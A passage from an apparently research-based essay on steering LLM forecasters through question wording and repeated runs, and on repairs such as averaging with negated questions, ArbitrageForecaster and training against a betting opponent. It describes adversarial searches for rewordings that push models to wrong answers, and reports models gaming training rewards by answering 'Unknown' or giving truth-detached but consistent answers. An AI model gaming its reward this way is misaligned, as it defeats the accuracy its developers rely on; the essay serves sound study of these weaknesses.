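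They found a sharper contrast in a legal classifier, a model trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact from a case, the prediction changed only if it had been close to 50%. They then paraphrased the most important fact, as measured by the model's attention weights. This reversed half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" predictions, so someone who wanted the model to predict a violation would have had a good chance of succeeding.

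That attack needs access to the model's internal workings. If the operator of a committed forecaster publishes the full model, everyone has that access, including askers.

The closest precedent for a forecaster that accepts only ordinary queries is *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which searched for rewordings of 347 multiple-choice questions that all its target models had answered correctly. One language model proposed rewordings, and the program kept those that made a chosen wrong answer more probable. A second model rejected any that had changed the meaning, and the next round began with the best of the remaining rewordings. For most models, the search stopped improving within about 30 rounds.

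The table shows how often they got a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation, given 30 tries.

| Model | Original wording | Searched rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% |
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% |

Liang and colleagues repeated the original question 30 times, which is a fair control for luck, but they didn't compare their search with 30 random paraphrases, so the results don't separate the effect of guiding the search from the effect of rewording alone. Some of the successful rewordings probably weren't true paraphrases. Two people reviewed a sample of the second model's decisions, and of the rewordings it had accepted as equivalent, one reviewer rejected 23% and the other 32%. These small models are also far weaker than the leading forecasters of late 2026.

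The method would still suit forecasting well. Liang and colleagues had to read the probability of the wrong answer from the model's output scores. A forecaster gives a probability as its answer, so the department could see after each query how far, and in which direction, the new wording had moved the tram's forecast. Nobody seems to have published such a search over equivalent forecasting questions, and the ninefold advantage in chess may not carry over to forecasting.

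An asker may have to search for wording that shifts the forecast separately for each forecaster. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) cites earlier findings that the worst paraphrases differ from model to model and are hard to recognise in advance, even with full access to the model. In *PROOF* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in 18 models, a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8.

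Broad types of rewording seem to transfer better between models. Thakur and colleagues found that the most damaging types were largely the same across their eight models. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions eliminated 48.9% of the correct answers, while adding blank space eliminated 11.7%. Both testers and askers could use that ranking to focus on the more damaging types. Liang and colleagues found that successful rewordings also tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, so an operator could block some of them by limiting question length.

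### Reporting the most convenient run

An asker who can't find a better wording can ask the same question again. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) describe AuditForecast, a system that calculates a starting probability and then adjusts the odds for each further piece of evidence. They ran it five times on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation between runs averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

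They describe the forecasts as highly stable, which is reasonable for someone who takes a single run. Someone who takes 20 runs and reports the most convenient one gains about 7.5 points on average if the standard deviation is 4 points. This is because the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the gain for other numbers of tries and under a rule that each reported forecast must be the median of five runs.

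| Forecasts to choose from | Average gain, single runs | Average gain, medians of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 5.4 points |

If the tram's average forecast were 58%, the department could expect to report 65.5% by picking the highest of 20 runs, and the residents' group 50.5% by picking the lowest. That 15-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap from wording in the original example, even though neither side changed the wording. On 4% to 6% of the questions, the standard deviation was 10 points or more, enough for an average gain of nearly 19 points. The median rule roughly halves the gain and requires five times as many runs per try, but an asker can still choose among medians.

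Repeated forecasts can be very highly correlated and still leave an asker several points to gain. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses and about 4% between repeated runs. Because a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, that 4% corresponds to a fifth of the overall standard deviation. If a forecaster's probabilities varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same proportion would imply 4 points between runs, as in AuditForecast.

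Repetition matters more when the output is a yes-or-no conclusion. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed simulated data and decided whether it showed that returns were predictable. For three current models, two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. An asker who published only "the forecaster expects the tram to open on time" could exploit such reversals when the probability was near 50%.

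### Who chooses the wording

The simplest restriction is to make the asker fix the wording before seeing any answers. This is hard to enforce with a committed forecaster, because the model is already available and the asker can try out wordings beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which tested whether 11 combinations of prompt and settings could produce false results, proposes that researchers register their prompt and settings first, then apply them to a model that had not been released when they registered. The Eastmere department could likewise register its question in spring and put it to the next version of the forecaster.

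This stops the department from searching for a favorable wording, but it can still exploit a bias that it expects the next version to share. Most of the models in OptimismBench overestimated the probability of whichever outcome the question named, so the department could reasonably guess, even without testing, that "Will a passenger ride?" would raise the forecast for that outcome.

Drawing the wording by lot deals with both problems. The operator would publish a list of equivalent questions, including negated versions, and use a public random event, such as a lottery result on an agreed date, to select one. If the list has 20 questions and the department adds one that produces a forecast 12 points higher than the others, the expected forecast rises by only 0.6 points. The department could still fill the whole list with favourable wordings, so each side should write half of it. Where the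 cost allows, asking all 20 questions and publishing every answer would be better still, because readers would see the spread and no draw would be needed.

Thakur and colleagues make a similar recommendation for benchmarks. They criticise tools that search for the best prompt and discard the rest, and propose keeping every result and reporting the range. On 15 mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 93.3% with one such tool. With their own method, which used a different set of prompts, its scores ranged from 26.7% to 100%.

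A public log of all queries would reveal a search, but it has to include exact repeats, since those alone can gain 7.5 points. Readers could then allow for the search. For example, a forecaster that averages 58% would produce a highest forecast of roughly 65.5% in 20 runs. The log is useless if the asker can try out questions elsewhere, such as through a colleague's account or on a downloaded copy of the model. Instead of releasing the model for download, an operator could publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and accept queries only through a logged service. Outsiders could later verify that the model hadn't changed, but they couldn't inspect it freely in the meantime.

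An operator could still pay people to attack a forecaster that has passed. Paleka and colleagues suggest training forecasters against an adversary that writes checks it expects them to fail, and the operator could offer a prize to people who find such checks before an asker does. Suppose the prize for a 10-point wording gap is $10,000. Trying 100 wordings at $8 each costs $800, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of success is above 8%. If capable testers know about the prize and nobody claims it, they probably think their chances are lower than that, which is more informative than finding no gaps in a random sample of the same size. The prize would also attract questions that are almost but not quite equivalent, so the operator would need a person to compare their resolution criteria before paying.

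## Whether forecasters can be made consistent

Besides restricting who chooses the wording, an operator can try to limit steering by making the forecaster less sensitive to wording, either by adjusting an existing model's answers or by retraining the model. Most of these changes improve results on the check they are designed for. Their effect on other checks is much harder to predict, and some have made those results worse.

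### Averaging a question with its opposite

Suppose the evidence supports a 53% chance that the Eastmere tram will carry a paying passenger by 30 June, and the forecaster adds 5 points to whichever outcome the question names. It answers 58% to the original question and 47 + 5 = 52% to the negated one. The second answer implies a 48% chance of a passenger, and the average of 58% and 48% is 53%. The bias has cancelled. In general, if the unbiased probability is θ and the bias is b, the two answers are θ + b and 1 − θ + b, and

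½[(θ + b) + 1 − (1 − θ + b)] = θ.

The cancellation is exact only if the bias is the same size for both questions. If the forecaster added 8 points to the original question and 2 to the negated one, the average would still be 3 points too high. Averaging also does not remove a slant.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a test of this method on 100 events from its benchmark, Prophet Arena. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between the forecasts in each of ten probability ranges and the share of those forecasts that came true. Lower is better for both measures.

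| Model | Brier score, original question | Brier score, averaged with opposite | Calibration error, original question | Calibration error, averaged with opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.153 | 0.140 |

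Calibration improved for four of the five models, which fits the idea that models lean towards Yes. The Brier score also improved for four, though not the same four. With only 100 events, some of these small differences could be luck.

The same experiment included three rewrites of the standard instructions: a shorter one, a longer one and one written by Grok 4. Each model's Brier score changed by at most about 0.01. Averaging the forecasts from all four versions helped little, which the study attributes to the forecasts already being similar.

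The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how similar the four forecasts were. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the separate forecasts minus their variance. GPT-5's four Brier scores average 0.1615 and its combined forecast scored 0.160, so the variance was about 0.0015, which is a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 6 points for Llama 4 Scout, and the other models fall in between. If the spread was similar on every question and roughly normal, the highest and lowest of the four forecasts typically differed by 9 to 14 points. Run-to-run noise accounts for some of that, and rounding makes the estimate imprecise. Even so, a model's Brier score can evidently stay stable while rewording shifts its forecasts by as much as in the Eastmere example. The test also reworded only the instructions, which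 an asker normally doesn't control, and apparently didn't reword the event questions.

An operator could average the forecasts from several wordings of the question. If the residents' group submits a wording that lowers the forecast by 12 points, and the operator averages the result with forecasts from four neutral paraphrases, the average falls by only 12/5, or 2.4 points. This works only if the paraphrases are neutral. A program asked to reword "Will the long-delayed Eastmere tram finally carry its first paying passenger?" may well mention the delay in every version. Writing the paraphrases from the resolution criteria instead of the title would avoid most of this problem.

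A cruder kind of averaging made forecasts worse. When the experimenters asked each model ten times for a Yes or No and used the share of Yes answers as the forecast, Brier scores rose to between 0.231 and 0.267. A model that would give an event a 70% probability will probably answer Yes almost every time, so the share of Yes answers exaggerates its confidence.

### Prompts that ask for consistency

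In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried telling GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 how to be consistent. In their first prompt, they told the model to write the opposite of the question and then answer both together. The model would then reason about the same pair of questions whichever version an asker submitted.

The second prompt told the model to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version instead. This defence against steering is appealing because a standard form of the Eastmere question would leave out "finally". The table shows the share of checks that failed. A negation or paraphrase check fails when the mismatch is more than 20 points, as in the original tests of those checks.

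| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The first prompt reduced GPT-4's negation failures from 19 of 175 pairs to 5, as intended. But GPT-4's paraphrase failures rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18, and GPT-3.5-turbo's also rose. GPT-4's five extra failures could be chance, and Fluri and colleagues call the result only a small bit of evidence that improving consistency on one check needn't improve it on the others.

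The standard-form prompt didn't reduce paraphrase failures in either model. Different wordings of a question often produced different "standard" forms. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions also confused the models, but they think a better prompt may exist. Current models follow complicated instructions far more reliably than GPT-4 did, so the idea is worth testing again.

### ArbitrageForecaster

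Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic repair from their arbitrage metric. To measure a violation, they already had to find the consistent prices to which a trader would move the forecaster's answers. Their ArbitrageForecaster reports one of those prices as its forecast:

1. It writes one or more questions logically linked to the one asked, such as its negation.
2. It puts each question separately to an ordinary forecaster.
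3. It calculates the trader's consistent prices and returns the price for the original question.

For a negation, this means averaging the log-odds. The Eastmere answers were 58% for the event and 47% for its negation, which implies 53% for the event. They become 55.5%, the same as a simple average to one decimal place. The difference matters near certainty. If the forecaster gives an event 89% and its negation 1%, a simple average gives the event 94%, while the trader's price is 96.6%.

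Averaging a forecaster's answers to a question and its paraphrase doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the paraphrase check. Suppose the forecaster gives a question 50%, its paraphrase 60% and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. Someone who asks the first question gets the average of the first two answers, about 55%. Someone who asks the second gets the average of the second and third, about 65%, so the gap between the two questions is still 10 points.

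Paleka and colleagues therefore apply the procedure to its own output. After four rounds with paraphrases, the forecast is an average of the answers to a chain of five wordings, with weights 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. They prove that if the answers along the chain converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, the violations shrink to zero as the rounds continue.

How much this limits steering depends on whether the askers' wordings belong to the same chain. If every wording shifts the log-odds by an independent random amount, four rounds cut the typical gap between forecasts for neighbouring wordings in a chain to about 23% of its original size. But two askers who write their questions independently may start chains that share no wordings, in which case the gap shrinks only to about 52%. A test that draws its paraphrases from the forecaster's own chain would therefore overstate how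 much the repair limits steering.

Cost is another limit. All ten checks together take 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that by 49. With GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost of about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four. They tested only a few combinations. The table gives results on news questions after four rounds, or four successive applications for expected evidence. The upper rows show the share of checks that failed.

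| Measure | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| ExpEvidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Cond | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Average arbitrage metric, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
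| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced failures on the check it used, and the one that combined negation and paraphrase reduced failures on both. Effects on other checks ranged from helpful to severely harmful. The negation repair more than tripled failures of the And check, which requires that two events together be no more likely than either alone. This may be because the model gives probabilities that are too low for questions such as "Will at least one of these two things fail to happen?" Subtracting such a probability from 100% would overstate the chance that both happen.

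The negation repair also made the forecasts less accurate, whereas averaging a forecast with the answer to the opposite question improved accuracy for most of the stronger models in Prophet Arena. Averaging in a second answer helps only if that answer is reasonably good, and GPT-4o mini may have handled negated questions badly. The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions of the repair improved accuracy, almost entirely in the first round. Paleka and colleagues had expected the expected-evidence version to help because it makes the forecaster consider a related event before settling on an answer. Across all their experiments, they found no reliable gain in accuracy or on checks the repair hadn't used.

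### Answering related questions together

Asking all the questions at once has been the most effective fix that doesn't require retraining. When Andrews and Sarkar tried it on stock returns, it removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

Averaging repeated answers helped much less, because this model's answers barely varied between runs and there was little noise to remove. Averaging can't raise the arbitrage profit above the average for the separate runs. Any fixed set of bets earns from the averaged forecasts exactly the average of what it earns from the separate ones, and a trader who can choose the best bets against each run does at least as well.

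The model's forecasts became more coherent when the prompt stated how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when the prompt told the model to count those frequencies itself, use them as starting estimates and then apply its judgement. Accurate counts without adjustment would have given perfectly coherent answers, so the model presumably miscounted or adjusted each answer separately.

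An operator could use joint questioning by publishing a fixed list of questions about the Eastmere tram, having the forecaster answer them together, and directing both the department and the residents' group to the list. Every reader would then see one coherent set of forecasts. The method is less useful if each asker makes a separate request, because two sets of answers can each be coherent and still disagree with each other. The operator also can't list every question in advance.

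### Training for accuracy alone

Training a forecaster to be accurate might also make it consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, from December 2025, offers a test of this with OpenForecaster, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

Most of the training questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model named an answer and gave a probability q that it was right. A correct answer earned 2 − (1 − q)² points, and a wrong one lost q². On yes-or-no questions, the reward was the negative of the Brier score. Both rewards scored each answer without comparing it to the model's answers on other questions.

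When the developers rewarded the model only for the probability part, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, which risked very little. To discourage this, they added the extra point for a correct answer, and the rate fell to about 4%.

Training cut the average arbitrage metric for paraphrases by 33%, from 0.030 to 0.020, but raised it for negations by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. For pairs of answers centred on 50%, these changes correspond to a paraphrase gap falling from 17 to 14 points and a negation gap growing from 21 to 25. The And check improved by 75% and the consequence check by 67%. Over all ten checks the metric fell by 15%. (The study's main text claims 44%, which its detailed results don't support.)

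The rise in negation violations may come from the mix of training questions. About 96% of them trained the model to name something likely and state its confidence, which is poor preparation for judging whether an event will fail to happen. More generally, accuracy training may not remove wording effects, because the best answer under a Brier-score reward is the probability of Yes given everything in the prompt, including the phrasing. If loaded wording predicted outcomes in the training questions, training would reward the model for responding to it.

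### Training against a betting opponent

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) formalises this problem for ordinary text training. Suppose half of the text about the Eastmere tram comes from writers who say it will open on time and half from writers who say it won't. The optimists write 56% of their text in a formal style, and the sceptics 44% of theirs. A model that predicts this text perfectly has a 56% chance of agreeing that the tram will open on time when the context is formal, and a 44% chance when it is informal. The 12-point gap reflects a real pattern in the text, so neither more data nor a larger model will remove it.

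This looks like the defence of wording as evidence, and Dragonevskiy accepts that the model's inference is sound for the training text. But once the model is in use, the asker can choose the style, so the style is no longer evidence about the tram. The operator has to specify which changes of wording should not affect the forecast and train the model to ignore them.

Dragonevskiy tried this on small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave probabilities for statements of fact, such as which of two mountains is higher, rather than for forecasts. During training, an opponent bet against each model's answers, and the model received a penalty equal to the opponent's guaranteed profit. The opponent could exploit mismatches between a statement and its negation, or between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

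In the first experiment, four runs combined this penalty with training on known facts. Negation violations almost vanished, but two of the runs became consistent by giving answers that no longer tracked the truth, and their accuracy on questions that required a short chain of reasoning fell to chance. A model could evade the opponent by answering 50% to every question, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

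The second experiment added a Brier-score penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements known to be true or false. The table compares the methods for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by the opponent's guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is half the mismatch between the two probabilities.

| Training | Negation, median | Between formats, mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
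| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and betting opponent | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With all three parts, eight of ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy set beforehand, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training on facts alone. The Brier penalty explains part of the improvement on negation, because it already pushes a statement and its negation towards opposite values. The penalty had no effect on the mismatch between formats, which fell because of the betting opponent.

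The format result is closer to steering by wording, and consistency there is much less complete. An average profit of 0.041 means the same statement still got probabilities about 8 points apart in the two formats, compared with 23 points after training on facts alone.

Replacing each pair of inconsistent answers with the nearest consistent pair was a poor substitute for training. On the untrained model, it raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on pairs of differently presented statements from 50.0% to 46.8%. For the latter pairs, the nearest consistent value is the midpoint of the two answers. Moving both answers there can't worsen their total Brier score, but it can put a correct answer on the wrong side of 50%.

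The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. Four further runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger Brier penalty did not collapse, but that is too few to be sure these changes prevent it. In another experiment, the opponent had to learn which bets were worth making. It faced equal numbers of genuine opportunities and decoys, and eventually put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones. An operator who wanted to train on ordinary questions would need a similar opponent, because nobody can list every inconsistency in advance.

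Dragonevskiy also warns that coherence in an untrained model can result from overconfidence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed almost no incoherence by the study's main measure, but it was also close to certain about nearly everything. The test included claims about fictional people and objects, for which 50% was often the only justifiable answer. SmolLM3 was rightly confident about real things and unsure about invented ones. Including some unanswerable questions would help testers tell these two kinds of model apart.

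### Changes of mind that can be predicted

Consistency also applies over time. If a forecaster gives the tram 60% today and knows that it will read a progress report next month, its forecast may go up or down, but the expected change must be zero. A forecaster that expected to be at 65% next month should say 65% now. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale. In symbols, if f₁ is the forecast now and f₂ the later one,

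E[f₂ − f₁ | what the forecaster knows now] = 0.

The expected-evidence check applies the same rule to imagined evidence, while a martingale test uses the changes that actually occur. The tester records the forecasts for many questions before and after new information arrives, then fits

f₂ − f₁ = α + β(f₁ − 50) + error,

with probabilities in percentage points. Both α and β should be zero. A positive β means that the forecaster tends to move further in the direction in which it already leaned, as people do when they read new evidence as support for their first impression. Like the other checks, the test needs no outcomes.

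A tester can also compare a model's first impression with its answer after reasoning at length, and this version bears on wording. Suppose β is 0.2, and two phrasings of the tram question produce first impressions of 58% and 46%. On average, reasoning would turn these into 59.6% and 45.2%. The gap would grow from 12 points to 14.4, and extra thinking would make steering easier. A negative β would shrink the gap. (Random variation in the first answer makes β negative by itself, so the tester should use the median of several runs.)

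Language models seem to have trouble with this kind of consistency. Dragonevskiy cites *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, by Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), as evidence that the models don't update as probability theory requires. Training could penalise predictable changes, but it would need a second measure alongside that penalty, because a forecaster that ignored every progress report about the tram and never changed its forecast would pass the test perfectly.

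### Whether to train on the checks

In a 2026 position paper, Pres and colleagues call for optimising language models for self-consistency. Andrews and Sarkar cite the paper as an example of rewarding groups of answers together, which they favour because rewarding each answer separately gives a model little reason to consider related questions. Their own measure would suit such training because a computer can calculate the exact guaranteed profit for any set of answers. A reward estimated by another model would be noisier. Their measure would also allow training on events far in the future.

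There is a mathematical argument that forecasts can be made consistent without losing accuracy. For any incoherent set of forecasts, the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, has a lower total Brier score whatever happens. Incoherence therefore has no benefit for a forecaster that is already as accurate as possible. But the argument compares only final answers and doesn't cover how a model will behave during training. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs show that a model can reduce its penalty by sacrificing accuracy.

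Rewarding consistency can also mean different things. Dragonevskiy describes a related method by Pres and colleagues as rewarding agreement between repeated answers, not coherence across related claims. A forecaster that always answers 58% to one wording and 46% to another would score perfectly on agreement, and the Eastmere department could exploit the difference every time.

The main objection is that a check stops being a good test once developers train on it. Paleka and colleagues raise this objection in their discussion of future work. They cite their own ArbitrageForecaster, whose negation repair improved the negation score but made the forecasts less accurate.

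Once an operator trains a forecaster to pass consistency checks, readers can no longer use its consistency as a sign of accuracy. The training can still limit steering through question wording if the forecaster also gives equal answers to equivalent questions whose wordings weren't in the training. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the forecaster became consistent by understanding the world better or by drilling.

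The evidence that forecasters can be made consistent is encouraging but narrow. Dragonevskiy trained models on negations phrased as "it is not the case that" and tested a second family of models, Phi-3.5, on "it is false that". On the new phrase, the opponent's median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. The probabilities of a statement and its negation therefore missed a total of 100% by about 1 percentage point instead of 25. On the familiar phrase, the profit was almost zero, so the model had partly learned a particular phrase.

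Some of the improvement carried over to a rule that the opponent had never used. If one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. Training on facts alone increased violations of this rule from 0.0036 to 0.020, while adding the betting opponent and the Brier penalty reduced them to 0.0015. In the earlier experiment without the Brier penalty, violations of the rule for joint events were 0.069, about the same as the untrained model's 0.070.

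All these test statements came from the same kinds of template as the training statements. They resemble a careful tester's mechanical rewordings more than the wordings a transport department would invent. A harder test would have people who want a particular answer write new versions of real forecasting questions, then compare the trained forecaster with the original forecaster on those versions. If the testers write their questions only after the operator of a committed forecaster has fixed and published the model, the operator can't have trained on them.
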